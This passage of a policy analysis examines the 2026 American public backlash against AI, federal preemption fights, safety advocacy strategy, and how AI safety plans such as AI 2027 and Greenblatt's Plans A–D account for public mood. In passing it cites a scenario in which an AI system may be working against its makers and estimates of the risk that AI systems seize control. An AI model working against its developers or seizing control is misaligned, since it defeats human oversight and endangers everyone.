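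Federal AI laws will need support from both parties until at least January 2029 because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto. The FRONTIER Act began as a deal between the parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group found the June draft too weak to address the dangers of advanced AI. But the July version offered Republicans a single national standard and gave Democrats audits and emergency powers.

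Trahan's November version drops the single standard, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version is less likely to become law, but would probably do more for safety if it did. Democrats' stronger position could therefore improve the bill but keep it from becoming law.

The Affordability and Jobs Act nearly met that fate. The Standard reports that the investment firm TD Cowen cut its estimate of the bill's chances from 40% to 25% after the elections. Democrats who opposed it argued that the party should wait until it controlled both houses and could get a better deal, according to CBS News (*Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). The bill passed anyway, with the votes of 14 Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats. But it had years of negotiation behind it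 and Trump's support, and the FRONTIER Act so far has neither.

There are also signs that the parties can still work together on AI. Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, with two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair and more than two dozen members. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, agreed in November that Washington should handle national and international risks and leave states to protect consumers, workers and children.

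Data centers divided state legislators less than most issues in 2025. *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities* (Bernard, 2025) found that just over half of the 160 bills that cut incentives for data centers or dealt with their side effects had at least one Republican sponsor. A single Republican sponsor is weak evidence of bipartisan support, though, and the review came before most of the rise in opposition.

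Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, told the podcast ChinaTalk that he expects politicians in both parties to decide in 2027 that they can't face another election without having done something about AI. That would produce bills, but the parties could still want different ones. Polls suggest that their voters already agree on independent testing more than on most AI questions. The disagreement most likely to stop a federal law is over what happens to state laws.

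### Federal protection from hostile states

A company that faces angry legislatures in several states has good reason to want Congress to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Based on its own assumptions, the CCIA estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mainly through taxes on the growth it expects from faster AI adoption.

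The table lists the main attempts to override state AI laws and some of the responses to them, as Broadband Breakfast describes them.

| Date | Step | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | States stay free to legislate |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | A Justice Department task force can sue states; those with "onerous" laws lose some federal broadband money |
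| March 2026 | The White House publishes a framework | Asks Congress for one national standard |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI law | A weaker law, based on giving people notice |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes a policy statement | Would treat a law like Colorado's as invalid where it conflicts with federal rules |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Would stop states adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
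| November 2026 | Trahan outlines a new version | Would let stricter state laws stand |

Under Trump's order, the administration can threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of money, but it can't cancel their laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to go further. Threats may still be enough to make states change their laws. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the suits xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. Its legislators may have had other reasons, and the old law dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring, not with training frontier models. But a state that wanted to require tests of frontier models would have to expect similar lawsuits.

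The backlash also makes preemption harder to pass. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it. State Republicans are resisting preemption too. Keith reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objects to the FRONTIER Act's three years of preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". With Democrats in control of Congress, a law that only blocks state AI laws has little chance of passing before 2029, unless supporters attach it to the annual defence bill.

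A federal law that overrides state AI laws could make frontier AI harder to govern if it requires only reports from companies. States could no longer try stricter rules, and restoring their power to do so would take another act of Congress. But a federal law with audits and emergency powers could override every state law and still be stricter than the ones now in force, which mostly require disclosure.

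### Fewer releases and less scrutiny

Outsiders learn a lot about frontier models by using them. Researchers look for dangerous abilities, journalists report failures, and customers complain. If every release brought protests, lawsuits and new legal duties, a company might keep its best model private and use it for its own research. The public would then know less about AI while the riskiest work continued.

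Some bills in Congress could strengthen this incentive to keep models internal. Some duties in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act begin only when a company offers a model to others, so a company could avoid those duties by using the model only internally. However, the FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers internal use.

Masley thinks limits on new data centers mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while training continues and the public's understanding of what models can do falls further behind. He may be right that customers would lose out first. He also points out that governments are lucky that frontier models need a few enormous campuses, because everyone can see where they are. Pressure on those sites could push companies to spread the work among smaller buildings.

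Almost all of this is conjecture. No frontier company is known to have withheld a model because the public was hostile, and the training pauses of 2026 followed security incidents. Holding back a model also loses a company sales to its rivals, and it needs that revenue for its next data center. The incentive to hold back a model would be much stronger if AI sped up research so much that a company gained more from using a model than from selling it. Lawmakers could remove most of the legal incentive by making duties apply from the start of training or internal use.

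### Rivals abroad

Trump presented the Affordability and Jobs Act as a way to compete with China. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that he contrasted the 11 nuclear plants China had opened in four years with the one the United States had built. Companies can make the same argument against limits on training. American developers already face moratoriums and permit delays, while their Chinese rivals seem to face little organised opposition, so any further limit might give China the lead. Local opposition could therefore make politicians less willing to slow frontier AI deliberately, even if the opposition itself barely slows it.

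The argument that China's progress is a reason to reject limits at home would be more convincing if the government were doing all it could to slow China down. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The same reasoning would also justify refusing those sales. If Congress passes the tighter chip controls that House leaders support, advocates of a slower pace in the United States can reply that Chinese developers will be short of computing power too.

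### Should safety advocates join the opposition?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether to build a popular movement. Leicht told readers of his newsletter that he has no objection to people taking part in AI politics, but he opposes "building and incubating" public engagement as a strategy. Opponents can dismiss an organised campaign as astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support, and people who joined for their own reasons then lose credibility too. He argues that nobody needs to build a movement if the public is as worried as campaigners believe, and that campaigners should probably leave alone a movement that depends on outside coordination.

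Developers already accuse their opponents of taking outside money, usually with little evidence. If AI safety donors paid for local campaigns against data centers, the accusation would be partly true. But Leicht's argument leaves out people who are worried and don't know what to ask for or whom to ask, and an organisation can help them write to their representative without faking their concern.

John Sherman, the podcast host who worked briefly for the Center for AI Safety, replied angrily to Leicht. He said that no mass movement has ever succeeded without large numbers of people, that people trust their neighbours more than experts, and that a small group in San Francisco shouldn't decide who gets to discuss a threat to everyone's family. His last point misreads Leicht, who wasn't trying to keep anyone out. The first two are harder to dismiss, because politicians rarely restrict a powerful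 industry when only specialists ask them to.

Masley's doubts are specifically about AI safety advocates joining the fight over data centers. He points out that few opponents of data centers give anything like AI safety as their reason. He also thinks that exaggerated claims about water and energy encourage people to see AI as a wasteful toy, which makes it harder to persuade them that it could become dangerous. And he argues that advocates who ask the public to take something as strange as human extinction seriously can't risk repeating statistics they know are wrong, though as far as he knows, no AI safety group does this.

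Masley also doubts that the fight slows AI much. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. That estimate is too low for the states that matter most. Losing a year's additions in a state with 2% of the country's new capacity would delay progress by about two days, and losing them in Texas would delay it by about a month. Masley is still right that a month is a small gain if the fight takes attention away from rules on training. He says he would be wrong about the backlash if it led to a national moratorium along with strict export controls.

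ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has taken the more direct approach of talking to lawmakers about extinction. Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most people and politicians have never heard of this risk. He thinks AI policy groups worry too much about seeming respectable. In his view, many experts were wrong to tell ControlAI that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction or binding rules. In a little over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign. Backing a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law that an industry opposes, so the number is weak evidence of what Parliament would pass. But it does suggest that advocates can get a hearing without talking about electricity bills.

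Alfour's results contradict Leicht less than they may seem to. ControlAI advertises to the public, but its evidence comes from briefing politicians, which doesn't require a mass movement. Masley would presumably also approve of telling people plainly what the worry is. The main disagreement is over coalitions. Lau and colleagues report that the Tech Oversight Project, for example, wants Democrats to pass laws on social media, AI and data centers. Such a broad coalition can win more votes than safety advocates could alone, but few of its members care most about frontier models, so its leaders may drop rules on those models first when they have to compromise.

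Safety advocates could reduce that risk by supporting data center opponents only on shared goals, such as public information about what a large campus is for. They would gain fewer allies, but wouldn't have to defend claims they don't believe.

### When the losses would outweigh the gains

Before the elections, states were free to pass their own AI laws, and Congress had a bill on frontier developers with sponsors from both parties. The backlash will have done more harm than good if it leaves less than that in place. This would most likely happen if Democrats insisted on a bill that Republican senators blocked or Trump vetoed, and public attention moved on before a new president took office in 2029. States could make up for part of the loss with their own laws. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would be worse, but it is less likely while Democrats control Congress.

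The effect also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes in the 2030s, a failed bill in 2027 may not matter much, because Congress will probably get another chance to legislate, perhaps after another serious incident. If it comes in 2028, the two years lost to a dispute over state laws would take up most of the time available.

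## How do AI safety plans and forecasts treat public mood?

Published plans for making advanced AI safe mostly leave the public out, or assume it has strong opinions but little influence. This is a reasonable simplification if AI systems can do all AI research by 2027, because Congress could hardly pass a law in time. It is a serious gap if they reach that point around or after the November 2028 presidential election.

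### Karnofsky's imaginary company

Karnofsky's 2022 series *AI Strategy Nearcasting* divides its problem into two parts. The first is how Magma, an imaginary AI company, could prevent misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended. The second is deployment, where Magma has to decide what to do with a system it thinks is safe without knowing how close its rivals are to building their own. An imaginary international agency shares some of these decisions.

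The public has almost no role in this set-up. Karnofsky allows for many new commercial uses of AI, and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, before the critical year, but he doesn't say how workers or voters would respond. The only sign of political change is the agency, which governments would have had to create.

He kept society simple because he trusts forecasts of what technology will make possible more than forecasts of which products people will use or how they will live. He also notes that we can predict decades of global warming but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks away. Public mood is similar. A planner in 2022 might have guessed that Americans would turn against a technology that threatened their jobs, but not that they would be voting on 25-megawatt limits four years later.

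A later plan for Magma, Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, lists three outcomes the company should plan for. AI could make Magma's human researchers obsolete, the company could destroy itself, or there could be a long coordinated pause. Public anger might help bring about the pause, but Magma can't control the timing.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the public much more attention. A team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team meant it as a prediction, not a recommendation. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field.

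In the scenario, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap AI worker, and 25% of Americans approve of the company while 60% disapprove. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on beating China. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. After the leak, 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, and Congress issues subpoenas.

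This has little effect in AI Futures Project's scenario. The government joins OpenBrain in an oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect system. China later offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favor talks, but the president sees no reason to stop while he is winning. AI Futures Project says in a note that Congress and the courts don't intervene because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop.

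Still, the backlash helps create the committee, and the vote is close enough that two members changing sides would have reversed the decision. In an alternative ending that branches off at the same meeting, OpenBrain slows down. Public anger therefore helps give government officials a say, but what happens next depends on who they are and what evidence convinces them. Planners could prepare by working out in advance who should sit on such a committee and which test results should oblige it to stop.

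### Plans sorted by political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by how much political will exists and estimates how much time each would leave for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months, from its lead over rivals |
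| D | A small team inside a company | Very little, with limited computing power |

He estimates the risk that AI systems seize control at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, where there is even less will than in Plan D. If these estimates are roughly right, few technical advances would reduce the risk as much as moving from Plan E to Plan A. He still advises people to focus on Plans C and D, which need the least help from politicians.

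A backlash doesn't automatically move anyone up the list. Voters who want lower electricity bills don't make a company more willing to hold back a dangerous model. Plan C also depends on one company having a lead over the others. Data center delays affect many developers at once, so they give everyone a little more time without extending that lead.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act allow a delay of about four and a half months, which is within the range Greenblatt gives for Plan C. But if the Secretary of Commerce suspended only the leader's model, rivals could use those months to catch up, which would leave the leader no time for safety work. Suspending every comparable model would avoid this, though the Secretary would presumably need separate findings for each.

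A backlash could even make Plan D worse. The small safety team in that plan has to compete with its colleagues for computing power. If the company loses a site to the backlash, managers who care little about safety will probably cut the team's share before cutting the share for their next model.

### A plan that assumes wise politicians

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A. *AI 2040* is a recommendation in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

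Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write both scenarios, explains that America is wise in Plan A "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they plausibly would. The group therefore put much more work into explaining why China would agree than why Congress would. In the scenario, an alarmed president proposes joint regulation, and the United States and China trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that each side can inspect.

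SmarterX, a firm that advises businesses on AI, describes a scenario in which voters do matter at one point. In it, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI then becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential race, with candidates backing rival plans. Later, trustworthy AI advisers help voters and politicians see which policies would work. This is a hopeful account of where political will comes from, but it doesn't help anyone who needs that will before the advisers exist.

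In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that an American president can't carry out the plan alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and the Senate has to consent to treaties. A president who wins an election would still need to find officials to carry it out.

The backlash makes his point about the states more pressing, because they influence energy and construction. Governors in Texas and New York have shown they can stop permits by themselves. Plan A would move most of the country's AI chips to licensed sites, some of which would probably need new buildings, power lines or water. A county that has just voted against data centers may not want to host one that Chinese inspectors visit.

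Astral Codex Ten defends such planning by arguing that real political change happens only in crises, so whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape that change. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives examples of events that overturned presidents' plans, such as the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events. A politically unrealistic plan may still be useful in a crisis, as long as someone has worked out which parts a president could order the next day and which would need Congress.

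### Earlier forecasts of a backlash

Before 2026, few people published forecasts of public anger that were specific enough to check. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller came closest to predicting the backlash. In May 2023 he argued that a moral backlash could make artificial general intelligence much less likely by 2043. He expected people to see work on AI as shameful. He thought researchers would then leave the field, investors would sell their shares, and banks, landlords and other suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. In his view, this stigma could delay research substantially, while regulation alone could delay it only slightly.

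Miller was right to predict a backlash, which came after about two years, though he had allowed 20. He was less accurate about its causes. He named unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence as likely triggers. Fear for jobs is widespread, but data centers have produced far more organised action.

The backlash has also worked differently so far from how Miller predicted. There is little sign that people shun AI researchers or that suppliers refuse to serve their employers. Some lenders have become choosier, but developers are still adding capacity quickly. Permits and zoning votes, formal obstacles that Miller expected to matter less, have caused most of the delay, and they will probably set frontier developers back only a few weeks. He also thought that global limits would become feasible if the public in both the United States and China grew concerned, but Chinese respondents remain among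 the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. Nobody can settle his main forecast before 2043.

One reader of Miller's essay worried that there might be only a short period between most workers realising that AI could replace them and AI being able to do so. After that, striking would give workers no leverage. Americans who tell pollsters they expect job losses over ten or twenty years may have less time to use that leverage than they think.

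Only one of the figures for public mood in *AI 2027* can be checked so far, a march of 10,000 people in Washington, and it looks too high. No march of that size seems to have taken place there by early December. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports an early 2026 march past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta that organisers said drew up to 500 people, and another of 200 against data centers in Virginia's capital. But the scenario may have underestimated the public's influence, because angry Americans have stopped construction projects and removed council members, and in the scenario they only march and answer polls.

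The other figures are for July and October 2027. One in five Americans calling AI the most important problem would be a large change, since McGuire noted in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest list of such problems when he wrote. He still predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. Gardels agrees in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, and sees both parties moving towards giving the public a stake in the wealth AI creates.

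If they are right, the election may still have little to do with how companies train their models, because a candidate could win it by promising lower bills and a yearly dividend. Quartz (2026) reports that possible candidates are already taking positions, and that Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania wants data centers to pay for their own energy.

Technical forecasts usually leave out public mood. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 assume that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates don't include any delay from laws, protests or a lack of sites. These forecasters have good records. thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far and notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in forecasting AI in 2025. But skill at predicting what models can do may not carry over to predicting how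 voters will react.

### Can planners hold politics fixed?

The simplest defence of leaving politics out is that a plan would be too complicated to use if it also had to predict elections, court rulings and electricity prices. Assuming no help from politicians may also be prudent, because a plan that works without their help should still work if they provide it.

That second argument leaves out the harm a backlash can do. A backlash can take away sites, revenue or the freedom to choose when to pause, so a plan that assumes indifferent voters isn't a worst case. Planners also don't need to predict politics in detail. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues for plans that cover several possible futures, which makes it easier to see which route to success depends on the fewest conditions. It calls a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which works through four scenarios, the broadest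 published plan. Barnett and Scher favor building the ability to switch off AI development and then halting it. Planners could include public mood among the conditions they compare.

The strongest defence is that AI will advance faster than the law can change. The table compares the milestones in *AI 2027* with the American political calendar. In July 2025 the scenario's median date for the first milestone moved back by 18 months, so the last two columns show the comparison if all its dates slipped by that much.

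| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027* | Politics at that point | 18 months later | Politics at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI codes better than the best engineers | March 2027 | The new Congress is two months old | September 2028 | The presidential campaign is in its last two months |
| AI does all AI research better than people | August 2027 | Trump can veto any bill | February 2029 | A new president has been in office for a month |
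| Superintelligence | December 2027 | The first year of the Congress is ending | June 2029 | The next Congress is six months old |

Even the later dates may be too early. AI Futures Project says the gaps between milestones would also be longer if the first milestone came later. When the scenario came out, one author's median for the first milestone was 2030. In the group's newer scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene. All these dates come from one group, and many forecasters expect slower progress.

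The claim about Congress is probably right if the original dates hold. Bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would then have about seven months to pass it, get it past Trump and find people to enforce it before AI could do all AI research.

But politicians can act faster than they can pass laws. Governor Abbott froze Texas permits without waiting for a new law, and Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord about 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Congressional committees can demand a company's test results within weeks of a new Congress taking office. So public anger could affect a developer even in 2027, through a governor, a subpoena or its own employees.

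The defence fails if the later dates are right. AI would overtake the best engineers just before a US presidential election, and would overtake researchers just after the winner took office. Candidates would have spent a year making promises about AI, and the new administration's first decisions on it could be among its most important. A plan written in 2026 for that period needs to allow for a president who has promised to stop data centers, tax them, or build them faster than China does.

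### Three moods and two arrival dates

Public backlash against AI could fade, stay focused on data centers, or shift to frontier development. The table considers each possibility if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028 and if it arrives after 2030. If it arrives in 2029 or 2030, much will depend on who wins the 2028 election.

| Public mood | Arrival | What survives of a plan | Useful preparation |
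|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | By 2028 | Plans C and D, almost intact. Companies still choose their own delays | Safety work inside companies, and a short bill ready for the next serious incident |
| Fades | After 2030 | Plans C and D. Plan A loses one source of political will | Auditors and agencies with secure budgets, before attention fades |
| Stays on data centers | By 2028 | Plans C and D, with a few weeks' delay for most developers | A guaranteed share of computing power for safety research |
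| Stays on data centers | After 2030 | Safety research inside companies. Plans that rely on American sites weaken as building moves abroad | Records of where chips go, and agreements with the countries that host them |
| Turns on frontier development | By 2028 | Technical safety work, but companies lose control over the timing of pauses. Plan B is possible, mostly through executive action | Written criteria for stopping and restarting training, with evidence that outsiders can check |
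| Turns on frontier development | After 2030 | Plan A is at its most plausible. Plans for a fast or secret company project probably fail | Inspection technology, a draft agreement and regular contact with Chinese officials |

The institutions and rules that governments have already set up will matter most if the public mood fades. If Downs is right, an audit office that opens in 2027 with its own staff could still be inspecting developers in 2031, when few voters remember why Congress created it.

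If public anger stays focused on data centers, the risk to safety plans grows with time. A delay of a few weeks hardly affects a plan for 2028, but over five years developers could move much of their training abroad or spread it across smaller buildings. The estimate that two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips relies on sales records and on most chips being in enormous data centers. It may become less reliable if American voters make those data centers harder to build.

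The hardest case to prepare for is one in which the public turns against frontier development just before transformative AI arrives. Any new law would need Trump's acceptance or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, so the first response would probably be an improvised order or a voluntary promise. A company told to stop, with no rule for when it could start again, would have good reason to dispute the evidence or hide its most advanced work. Criteria agreed beforehand would leave it less to dispute. They would also help if a company stopped voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September.

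Some of this preparation has to start before the public mood is clear. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology the US and China would need to monitor each other's data centers would take one to two years to get ready. If work on it began only after a serious incident in 2028, a new president who wanted an agreement with China might have no way to verify compliance until 2030.
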